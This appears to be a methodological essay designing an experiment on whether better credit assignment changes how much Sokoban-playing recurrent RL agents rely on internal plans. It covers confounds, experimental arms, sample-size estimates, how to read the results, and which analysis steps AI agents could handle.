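Suppose an experimenter trains two groups of agents on Sokoban with the delayed +10 reward, a baseline group with the standard credit assignment method and a treated group with a stronger one. Suppose also that erasing the plan harms the treated agents less, as the hypothesis predicts. The treated agents may also be better players, be further along in training, have seen different boards or have been tuned more carefully. Any of these could create a false difference in planning or hide a real one.

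### Skill

Better credit assignment should produce a stronger player, and strength distorts the measures of planning. When an experimenter erases an agent's plan, an agent that solves 60% of levels can lose at most 60 percentage points, while one that solves 95% can lose 95, so skill tends to inflate measured reliance on the plan. Skill probably inflates the decoded-plan score too, since strong agents tend to have better plans. It has the opposite effect on thinking-time gain, because a strong agent has fewer failures left to fix. Bush and colleagues' fully trained agent solved 97.3% of unseen ordinary levels, so extra time could add at most 2.7 points on those levels.

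Training both groups for the same number of steps gives a sound estimate of the new method's total effect, including the effects of playing better. But the hypothesis concerns agents that solve the same share of levels. Pairing each treated run with a baseline run that has the same solve rate makes the groups differ in other ways, because the treatment affects the solve rate.

In the invented example below, the treatment adds 10 points to every run's solve rate and has no effect on planning. Runs also differ by luck, and lucky runs plan more and solve more. Reliance is measured in percentage points of solved levels.

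| Luck of the run | Baseline: levels solved | Baseline: reliance | Treated: levels solved | Treated: reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 60% | 20 | 70% | 20 |
| Average | 70% | 30 | 80% | 30 |
| Good | 80% | 40 | 90% | 40 |

Average reliance is 30 in both groups, so the true effect is zero. But if the experimenter compares only runs that solve 80% of levels, a lucky baseline run with a reliance of 40 is matched with an average treated run with a reliance of 30. The gap is also 10 points at 70%, so matching falsely supports the hypothesis. If lucky runs instead planned less because they had found good heuristics, the same procedure would make the treated agents appear to plan more.

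This bias can be large enough to reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, told some participants that Donald Trump had named a state judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for keeping the judge in office by 0.214 on a four-point scale. Among participants who placed themselves close to the judge ideologically, however, the estimated effect was an increase of 0.257. The information had made the judge seem more conservative, so the participants who placed themselves close to her were more conservative in the informed group than in the uninformed group.

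Montgomery and colleagues warn that dropping participants who fail a manipulation check causes the same problem. A Sokoban experimenter should therefore keep every run, including runs where credit assignment didn't improve and runs where the agent never learned to solve many levels.

Matching whole groups is a safer way to equalize skill than matching individual runs. The experimenter would use pilot runs to find how long each method must train to reach an average solve rate of, say, 80%. The experimenter would then train new runs for those lengths and include all of them, regardless of score. In the example, suppose longer training adds 10 points to each baseline run without changing its reliance. Both groups then contain runs at 70%, 80% and 90%, and each group's average reliance is still 30, which is correct.

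Group matching has its own weakness, since the baseline agents will usually have trained for longer. This gives them more time both to build a planner and to store answers, so the comparison can overstate or understate how much stronger credit assignment reduces planning. Comparing agents at equal training steps avoids this problem, so the experimenter needs both comparisons. If they agree, neither skill nor training length is a likely explanation for the result.

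### Stage of training

Planning may rise early in training and then give way to stored responses, as thinking did in Hanna and Corrado's corridor, so the result can depend on when the experimenter looks. Suppose that reliance follows the same rise and fall in both groups, but twice as fast in the treated one:

| Training steps | 50 million | 100 million | 200 million | 400 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
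| Baseline reliance | 10 | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Treated reliance | 20 | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| Difference | +10 | +10 | −5 | −5 |

Although the treatment has changed only the speed of learning, a snapshot at 100 million steps would support complementarity and one at 200 million would support substitution.

It is unclear whether planning fades like this in Sokoban agents, since the shrinking thinking-time gain on medium levels has several possible explanations. But a similar replacement occurs in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer can often answer either by using examples in its input (in-context learning) or by recalling what its weights have stored. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) tracked both abilities through long training runs. In-context learning appeared and then faded as stored answers replaced it, even on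 a task that the network could solve entirely from the examples. The training loss kept falling throughout and did not reveal the change. Earlier work had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, so the ability looked permanent.

*Dual Process Learning* (2024) found a similar shift in a set of BERT language models. Early in training, the models could classify an unfamiliar token as a noun or a verb from its position in the sentence. Later, they relied more on the word's identity.

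*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2025) found that the two strategies compete but also share parts of the same circuits. In the paper's setup, in-context learning could emerge quickly only because the strategy that later replaced it was slowly developing at the same time. If planning and stored responses share circuits in a DRC, better credit assignment could make planning both appear and end sooner.

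The fading is not inevitable, since Singh and colleagues also found a setup in which in-context learning persisted. The training data seem to matter. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the rise and fall in a simple model that chooses between a stored answer and one based on the input, and identified properties of the data that produce each phase. These studies all concern networks that learn to predict labels or words. They show that measuring a network at only one point in training can mislead, but they don't show that Sokoban agents go through the same rise and fall.

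The remedy is to save copies of every agent throughout training and compare how their reliance on planning changes over time. If stretching the time axis of one curve makes it match the other, the treatment has changed only the speed of learning. A lower peak, or a lower level after both curves have flattened, would be evidence of an effect beyond learning speed. The runs need to be long enough to show any decline in reliance, and 250 million steps may not be enough.

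Copies saved at the same step count are at different stages of training if their runs had different planned lengths, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, follows a schedule tied to that length. Bush and colleagues lowered it steadily from 0.0004 to zero over 250 million steps. At 100 million steps it was still 0.00024, whereas in a run planned to last 100 million steps it would have reached zero. The runs that supply the curves should therefore all use one schedule, and each shorter or longer run for group matching should complete its own schedule.

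The ranking of agents by skill can reverse during training. In Sokoban tests by Guez and colleagues, a plain convolutional network solved 25% of levels after 20 million steps and a ResNet solved 14%. After a billion steps, the ResNet solved 96% and the plain network solved 92%.

### Experience

A better learner soon visits different positions, which affects both the measurement of planning and the training itself.

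The measurement problem arises because researchers usually collect test data by letting each agent play, as Bush and colleagues did for each saved copy. Suppose that a solved level takes 30 moves and a failed one runs to the limit of 120. Boards from failed episodes then make up about 31% of the data for an agent that solves 90% of levels, but only about 11% for an agent that solves 97%. Many of these boards contain a stuck box and an agent wandering until time runs out, and its moves are probably hard to predict. The probe would then score better on the stronger agent, even if both agents plan equally well on ordinary boards.

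The experimenter can remove this difference by testing every agent on the same boards. The starting boards of new levels are best, because no agent has yet influenced them and every network begins with an empty memory. To use boards from the middle of a level, the experimenter would have to feed each network the same recorded moves, which might contradict the plan it had formed. A probe's correct answers still have to come from what each agent goes on to do from the shared board.

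Differences in training experience are harder to remove. An agent that rarely blocks a corridor sees the later parts of more levels and may learn to plan from those positions. Better credit assignment would then have caused the extra planning, but through what the agent saw rather than how training credited its moves. Adding an arm to the experiment in which both agents learn from the same experience could separate these two effects.

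Training both agents on recorded data alone is likely to fail. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, paired an active agent, which played Atari games, with a passive one that learned from the same data in the same order. The two networks differed only in their starting weights, yet the passive agent usually did far worse. After 100 million steps, the agents' preferred actions differed in more than 75% of states on average.

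Extra updates made the passive agent worse, so it was not undertrained. In another test, Ostrovski and colleagues froze a trained agent and let an exact copy keep learning from the frozen agent's data. The copy's play deteriorated rapidly in all but the easiest games. They attribute the problem mainly to actions that seldom appear in the data. The network can come to overestimate the value of these actions, and a passive agent never corrects the error by trying them.

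In Sokoban, a treated agent that learned passively from a baseline agent's play might therefore plan less only because it had learned badly. Passive learning might harm the DRC less than it harmed the Atari agents, because the DRC's training adjusts a policy directly while most of the Atari agents learned action values, but it would be risky to assume this.

Ostrovski and colleagues also found that the problem shrank considerably when 10 to 20% of the passive agent's data came from its own play, and disappeared at 50%. This suggests letting one baseline agent and one treated agent play, pooling their episodes equally, and training both on the pool. Both agents would then have the same experience, and each would have generated half of it. Each network would have to process every episode from the first move, because it cannot use the other network's memory.

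Pooling would weaken a treatment that relied on λ-returns, because V-trace makes credit fade faster through moves that the learner is less likely to make than the agent that played them. If V-trace multiplied credit by a further 0.9 at every step, the weight on an error ten steps after a push would fall from 0.54 to 0.19. The experimenter should therefore repeat the manipulation check on pooled data. If the treated agents still plan less when trained on pooled data, differences in experience cannot explain it.

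### Capacity and computation

A network may fail to plan under either method because it is too small, or because it is large enough to play well from stored patterns. In both cases the two groups will look alike, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that credit assignment makes no difference.

The number of weights and the amount of computation need separate tests, because computation matters in its own right. Ghugare and colleagues prove that, for some tasks, a policy with too little computing time can do as well as the best policy on every training task and still fail on infinitely many longer ones. A DRC with too few ticks might similarly learn heuristics that work on most training levels, whatever its method of credit assignment. But more computation is not always better, since performance often peaked at five passes through the recurrent block in the grid and puzzle tasks that Ghugare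 and colleagues tested.

Changing the number of ticks in a DRC doesn't change the number of weights, because every tick uses the same weights. Doubling the width from 32 to 64 channels roughly quadruples the weights in the recurrent layers but leaves the number of ticks unchanged.

A modest test would use five networks, three with three ticks and 16, 32 or 64 channels, and two with 32 channels and one or nine ticks. The experimenter would train each network with both methods and compare only agents with the same architecture. If the treatment reduces planning in the middle of the range and makes no difference at the ends, capacity explains the null results. The worry about large networks may be minor, because the larger DRC in Guez and colleagues' experiments depended less on having seen a level before.

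### Extra machinery

Some treatments add a component that the baseline lacks, such as RUDDER's reward predictor. If the predictor shared layers with the policy, its training would train those layers to predict the future. The agent might then plan more for a reason unrelated to credit, which could hide a real decline in planning. The extra weights might also increase planning.

Keeping the predictor entirely separate solves this problem. The agent should receive only the predictor's redistributed rewards, with no access to its weights or activations. But besides being more or less accurate than the baseline's rewards, these rewards arrive throughout the episode, vary in size and change as the predictor learns. Any of these differences could affect what the policy learns.

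A shuffled-reward arm tests for this. A separate group of agents gets the same kind of redistributed rewards, but the experimenter randomly reorders them within each episode before the agents learn from them. This preserves the reward sizes and the episode's total but removes the link between each reward and the move that earned it. Shuffling between episodes would be a mistake, because failed episodes could then receive the rewards of successful ones and the agents would learn nothing useful.

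Shuffling also does some harm of its own. A move gets credit only for rewards that arrive with it or after it, and shuffling puts some of them earlier. In an episode of T steps with total reward G, and with no discount, the expected reward from step t onwards becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward from step } t] = G \cdot \frac{T-t+1}{T}$$

In a 30-step episode, a push at step 5 gets 87% of the total on average, but a push at step 25 gets 20%. Agents in this arm may therefore play worse than the baseline, and they may plan less because they are weak. A gentler version would move each redistributed reward to a random later step, so that no reward comes before the move that earned it.

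If the treated agents plan less than the baseline but the agents with shuffled or postponed rewards do not, accurate credit assignment is probably the cause. If all of them plan less, the cause may be the changed pattern of rewards. The agents with shuffled or postponed rewards do not control for the side effects of treatments that change the discount or the unroll length.

### Tuning

Training in deep reinforcement learning depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate, and Pignatelli and colleagues describe standard methods as often brittle to these choices. If an experimenter tries fifty settings for the new method but uses the published ones for the baseline, the agents trained with the new method may be stronger only because their settings were better tuned. The difference in skill would then confound the comparison of planning. Settings can also affect planning directly. Bush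 and colleagues used a term that discourages the policy from becoming too certain, and a stronger version of it would make the agent's future moves less predictable.

The bias can also favor the baseline, because its published settings come from researchers who used the standard method, and a new method may need different ones.

An experimenter also can't reuse the baseline's results from an earlier paper. When Guez and colleagues retrained an older agent, I2A, it solved 84% of levels after a billion steps, although its original paper reported 90%. They suggest that differences in training explain the gap, such as using a fixed set of levels instead of newly generated ones.

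Both methods should therefore get the same number of trial settings, the same number of steps per trial and the same rule for choosing the best one. The rule should use the solve rate on a separate set of levels and never a measure of planning, or the experimenter could select for the result they hoped to find.

A method given more trials tends to look better even when every setting is equally good. If solve rates vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 5 trials will on average be 2.3 points above the mean, and the best of 20 will be 3.7 points above it. Retraining the chosen settings with new seeds removes this apparent advantage, but not the real advantage of searching more widely.

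Equal tuning budgets are not perfectly fair either, because RUDDER has additional settings for its predictor, so twenty trials cover less of its range of settings. Separate tuning may also leave the two groups with different learning rates. To check whether these differences affect planning, the experimenter can train a few agents of each method with the settings chosen for the other. If planning is lower under one group's settings regardless of the method, tuning is the better explanation.

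### Confounds that can only be bounded

An experimenter can remove differences in the network, the test boards, the number of tuning trials and the agent's access to a reward predictor, because they set these directly. Pooling episodes can remove differences in experience, but only in an arm whose training differs from the main experiment's. Differences in skill and in the timing of learning cannot be removed in this way, because the treatment causes them.

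What remains is to ask how large the error from skill would have to be to overturn the result. Let D be the difference in reliance at equal training steps, ΔS the difference in solve rate, and b the number of points of reliance that each additional point of solve rate brings. If the relationship is roughly linear, the difference at equal skill is

$$D_{\text{equal skill}} = D - b\,\Delta S$$

Suppose the treated agents' reliance is 8 points lower and their solve rate is 5 points higher. If b is anywhere between −1 and 1, the difference in reliance at equal skill lies between −13 and −3, so the treated agents still plan less. If their solve rate is 10 points higher, the range is −18 to +2, and they could plan either less or more. Saved copies of the baseline agent can suggest a plausible range for b but can't determine its value, because much besides skill changes during training.

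*Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2023) reports this kind of calculation for a survey experiment. It gives the range of possible effects for each share of respondents whose answers to a background question might have changed because it came after the treatment. The range included zero once that share reached 7%. A Sokoban study could likewise report the value of b at which its conclusion fails. If reliance drops by 8 points and solve rate rises by 5, that value is −1.6, so skill could explain the whole drop only if each extra point of solve rate reduced reliance by at least 1.6 points.

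## A full design, its sample size and how to read its results

The proposed experiment would train the same DRC(3,3) on Sokoban in five ways that differ in how well they assign credit, then compare how much the trained agents depend on their plans.

### Five arms and two factors

| Arm | How training assigns credit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | λ = 0.97, γ = 0.97, stretches of 20 moves | Baseline |
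| Low λ | The same, with λ = 0.5 | Weaker credit |
| High λ | The same, with λ = 1 | Possibly stronger credit |
| Redistributed reward | A separate predictor moves rewards to the earlier steps that changed its forecast | Stronger credit over long delays |
| True advantage | A solver scores every move | Upper bound |

The standard arm uses the settings of Bush and colleagues. The λ arms are a useful check on redistribution because they don't change when rewards arrive.

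The first factor is when the agent receives the +10 for solving a level, either immediately or 40 steps later, unless a pilot shows that a different delay works better. The second factor is the set of training levels, either a fixed pool of 10,000 or a new level for every episode. If episodes average 40 moves, a run of 250 million moves contains about 6 million episodes, so an agent trained on the fixed pool plays each level about 600 times. Testing that agent on both the pool and new levels would show whether any change in planning is limited to familiar levels.

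Crossing all the factors gives 20 groups. At 16 runs per group, the full design requires 320 runs and 80 billion moves, but most of the groups are not essential.

| Arm | New levels, late +10 | New levels, immediate +10 | Fixed levels, late +10 | Fixed levels, immediate +10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Keep | Keep | Keep | Add if affordable |
| Low λ | Keep | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| High λ | Add if affordable | Drop | Drop | Drop |
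| Redistributed reward | Keep | Add if affordable | Keep | Drop |
| True advantage | Drop | Keep | Drop | Add if affordable |

The true-advantage arm does not need the late reward, because the solver's scores are the same no matter when the +10 arrives. The first group to add back would be redistribution with an immediate +10, which would show whether redistribution matters more when the delay is long. That comparison combines the noise of four groups instead of two, so it needs twice as many runs per group to detect a difference of the same size.

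Seven groups remain, plus an eighth that matches the standard and redistributed agents for skill. This eighth group uses whichever method learns faster in pilot runs on new levels with the late +10, but trains for less time. The reduced design has 128 runs and at most 32 billion moves.

### A solver that scores every move

In the true-advantage arm, a solver calculates how good each move was, so training does not have to estimate it from later rewards. For each level, a program starts from the solved positions and works backwards, recording the smallest number of moves d from every position to a solution. The value of a position s, and the score of a move a that leads from s to s′, are

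$$V^*(s) = 10\,\gamma^{d(s)}, \qquad A^*(s,a) = \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

with V\* set to zero wherever the level has become unsolvable. At 30 moves from a solution, a position is worth 4.01. A move along a shortest solution scores 0, standing still scores −0.12, a step that the agent has to retrace scores −0.24, and a push that ruins the level scores −4.01.

These scores are never positive, so training should subtract the average score of the moves the policy might have made:

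$$\hat A(s,a) = A^*(s,a) - \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,A^*(s,b)$$

Good moves then get positive credit, and the expected update stays the same. The size of the scores also matters. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that it is very important not to rescale advantages to a standard size, so this arm needs its own tuning trials. The arm should also keep training its value output on the real returns, as the other arms do.

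The program has to check four moves from each of about 1.6 million positions on a board with 35 open squares. If it checks 10 million moves per second, a level takes less than a second and the fixed pool takes about two hours. New levels take far longer, roughly 45 days on one processor core for each training run. Sixteen runs would take about 11 days on 64 cores.

The scores only approximate the agent's true advantage. They ignore the box rewards and the step penalty, and including these exactly would take about a hundred passes over each board instead of one. They also assume perfect play after the move, so a push can score well even if the agent cannot follow it up. Every pause counts as a loss because the solver needs no extra time to compute, although a pause may help the network find a better route. This arm therefore discourages pacing, whatever effect the scores have on planning within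 a move. Forced thinking steps may help its agents more because they pause less on their own.

The solver also scores moves in levels that the agent has never solved, which no method of credit assignment can do from the agent's own experience. If agents in the solver arm still depend on their plans when every move comes with a nearly exact score, more realistic improvements in credit assignment are unlikely to remove planning. If planning falls only in this arm, the result is less informative, because the cause could be the better credit or the extra information.

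### One primary outcome and a fixed order of analysis

The primary outcome is reliance on the plan, measured by the effect of erasing it compared with the control. The main comparison is between standard and redistributed agents that trained on new levels with the late +10 and have the same average solve rate. The secondary outcomes are the net thinking-time gain from six extra steps and the result of the corridor test with its matched levels.

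The test levels have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. In the DRC(3,3) that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed, six thinking steps improved performance by 6.9 points on hard levels, 4.7 on medium levels and only 0.4 on ordinary ones. A 1-point change in the gain is about a fifth of the effect on medium levels and more than the whole effect on ordinary levels. The experimenter could use a solver to choose new levels with solutions long enough that pilot agents trained by either method fail about a quarter of the levels.

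Before the main runs begin, the experimenter would publish the levels, the code for every measure and this order of analysis:

1. Check whether redistribution improved credit for rewards more than 20 steps away, and keep every run whatever the answer.
2. Test the difference in reliance at the 5% level, meaning that a difference this large would appear by chance in at most 5% of such studies if the true difference were zero.
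3. If that test succeeds, test the thinking-time gain at the same level, and then, if that succeeds too, the corridor test. Stopping at the first failure keeps the chance of any false positive at 5%.
4. Report all other comparisons as estimates with intervals, including those at equal training steps, on familiar levels and in the other arms.

Whoever tunes the probes and edits should see only run numbers, not which arm each run belongs to.

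### How many runs

Each training run counts as one observation, however many levels the experimenter tests it on. Suppose that the measured outcome varies between runs that differ only in seed with a standard deviation of σ. The number of runs per group that gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% level is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

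If the thinking-time gain has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across seeds, the formula gives about 16 runs per group to detect a 1-point difference and 4 to detect a 2-point difference. At 250 million moves per run, that is 4 billion and 1 billion moves per group. The formula assumes the standard deviation is already known. A t-test, which estimates it from the same runs, needs 17 runs per group for the 1-point difference and 6 runs, or 1.5 billion moves, for the 2-point difference, so the correction matters mainly for the 2-point difference.

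The assumed spread of 1 point is a placeholder. If the real spread is 2 points, detecting a 1-point difference takes 63 runs per group and almost 16 billion moves. The spread may be large, because Taufeeque and colleagues report that their training runs were less stable than those in the original DRC work, with large swings over time. Averaging each measure over the last few saved copies of a run would remove some of this noise.

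A first estimate of the spread may require no training. Taufeeque and colleagues trained five seeds of each network and released their models, so an experimenter could measure the thinking-time gain in all five DRC(3,3) networks. But five runs give a poor estimate. If their standard deviation is 1 point, the true value could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.9, so each group could need between 6 and 130 runs. The released networks also trained for eight times as long and with an immediate +10 reward.

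A better approach is to start with eight runs in each of the eight groups and calculate the spread within groups, without comparing the groups' averages. If the groups vary about equally, this narrows the plausible range for the true spread to 0.84–1.23 times the estimate. The experimenter can then set the final number of runs without knowing which group plans more.

Part of the spread comes from testing on a limited number of levels. Suppose an agent solves 7% of all test levels only with thinking steps and 2% only without them. With 1,000 test levels, the measured gain of 5 points has a standard error of 0.95 points, almost as large as the assumed spread between runs. With 10,000 levels, the standard error falls to 0.3 points. Testing an agent on 10,000 levels with and without thinking steps takes at most about 2.5 million steps, or 1% of a training run, so adding test levels takes much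 less compute than adding runs.

Nobody has published how much reliance varies between networks. The closest figure comes from Taufeeque and colleagues, who counted the planning channels in five networks and found an average of 34 with a standard deviation of 3.8, or 11% of the average. Reliance measured 31 points in one of those networks. If it varied in the same proportion around that value, its standard deviation would be about 3.5 points, and 16 runs per group could detect a difference of about 3.5 points. But the number of planning channels may vary much more or less than their effect on behavior.

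### Reading the results

| Result | What the experimenter would see | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Planning falls only on familiar levels | Redistributed agents rely less on plans in the fixed pool, but not on new levels | Substitution through stored answers |
| Planning falls everywhere | Reliance and the secondary measures also fall on new levels | Substitution through rules that generalize; the hypothesis as stated |
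| Planning rises | Reliance is higher, especially on new levels | Complementarity |
| Planning does not change | The interval around zero is narrow, and credit assignment did improve | Indifference |
| Planning appears earlier but ends equal | Stretching the time axis makes the two curves match | Credit assignment affects the speed of learning; indifference for the finished agent |
| The measures disagree | For example, thinking-time gain falls but reliance does not | No argument until further tests explain the difference |

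The primary test uses new levels, so it will find no difference if planning falls only on familiar ones. In that case, stronger credit assignment would have helped the agents remember solutions, but developers could not rely on it to reduce planning in new situations.

If planning falls everywhere, the λ arms can help identify the cause. If the low-λ agents assign credit worse than the standard agents and also plan more, that would suggest credit assignment itself is the cause, since changing λ does not move any rewards. If low λ makes no difference, the experimenter should run a group with shuffled or postponed rewards before accepting the result.

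How much a null result shows depends on the size of the effects it rules out. With 16 runs per group and a spread of 1 point, an estimated difference of zero has a 95% interval of about ±0.7 points, which would rule out changes larger than about 15% of the 4.7-point gain on medium levels. With 6 runs per group, the interval is ±1.3 points, so the study could miss a change of more than a quarter of that gain. For reliance, 16 runs would rule out changes larger than about 2.5 points if the guessed spread of 3.5 points is right. Even a narrow interval does not test the hypothesis if credit assignment did not improve.

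The hardest result to establish is that planning appears earlier in one group but ends at the same level in both, because 250 million moves may be too few for planning to fade. Four runs of 1 billion moves in each of the two main groups would require another 8 billion moves. These runs could detect a large late decline but not a small one.

### Cost and existing code

The network has only 1,285,125 weights, which take up about 5 megabytes, so saving 50 copies from each of the 128 runs needs about 33 gigabytes. Most of the computing time goes to playing the game. Six of the eight groups have the late +10, and the wait doubles their steps, which brings the total to about 56 billion steps. At 10,000 steps per second, that would take 65 days on one machine or about 8 days on eight machines, but the laboratory would have to check that speed on its own hardware.

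A laboratory with less money could begin by varying only λ, on new levels with an immediate +10. Six runs at 0.5 and six at 0.97 would take 3 billion moves in total, or three and a half days on one machine at the same speed. If the spread is 1 point, these runs could detect a 2-point difference in thinking-time gain.

Starting from public code would save a lot of trouble, because Taufeeque and colleagues found the original DRC results hard to replicate, and another group's version learned more slowly and reached a lower peak. Taufeeque and colleagues have released their training code, probes, a fast version of the game and shortest solutions for many levels. Keeping IMPALA as the training algorithm would also be wise, since Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report in *Pacing Outside the Box* that preliminary runs with PPO solved substantially fewer levels.

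### Which parts AI agents could do

The analysis takes skilled work, and AI agents could do some of it. In their October 2026 study of a trained Sokoban network, Du and Chung withheld Bush and colleagues' paper from the agents and disabled web access. Du and Chung divided the paper's main results into 11 findings. Over three runs, each with about 44 hours of experiments, the agents recovered an average of 75.8% of these findings with supporting evidence.

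| Type of finding | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Reading future moves with probes | 99.1% |
| How the network builds and revises plans | 63.9% |
| Changing behavior by editing the plan | 60.5% |

The agents were good at finding plan representations but less reliable at using them in causal tests, and they missed the finding that routes grow from both boxes and targets. A supervising agent and regular self-reviews had discouraged the agents from changing direction too soon. When Du and Chung removed both, recovery fell to 57.9%, with a pronounced drop in the causal findings.

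The models may have seen the original paper in training, since it came out in April 2025 and some had later cutoff dates. But two other agent systems, built on the same or similar models, recovered less than 20% of the findings, so exposure alone does not explain the result. The newest model in the study dates from April 2026, so current agents may do better.

In a separate task, the agents had to train recurrent networks themselves before studying how those networks store information over time, and they recovered only 41.9% of the findings. This suggests that they should not be given the whole Sokoban experiment. They would be most useful for searching a differently trained network for plans stored in another form when the standard probes fail. Fixed scripts should run the erasures and their controls, because the primary outcome depends on these steps and the agents were weakest at causal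 tests.
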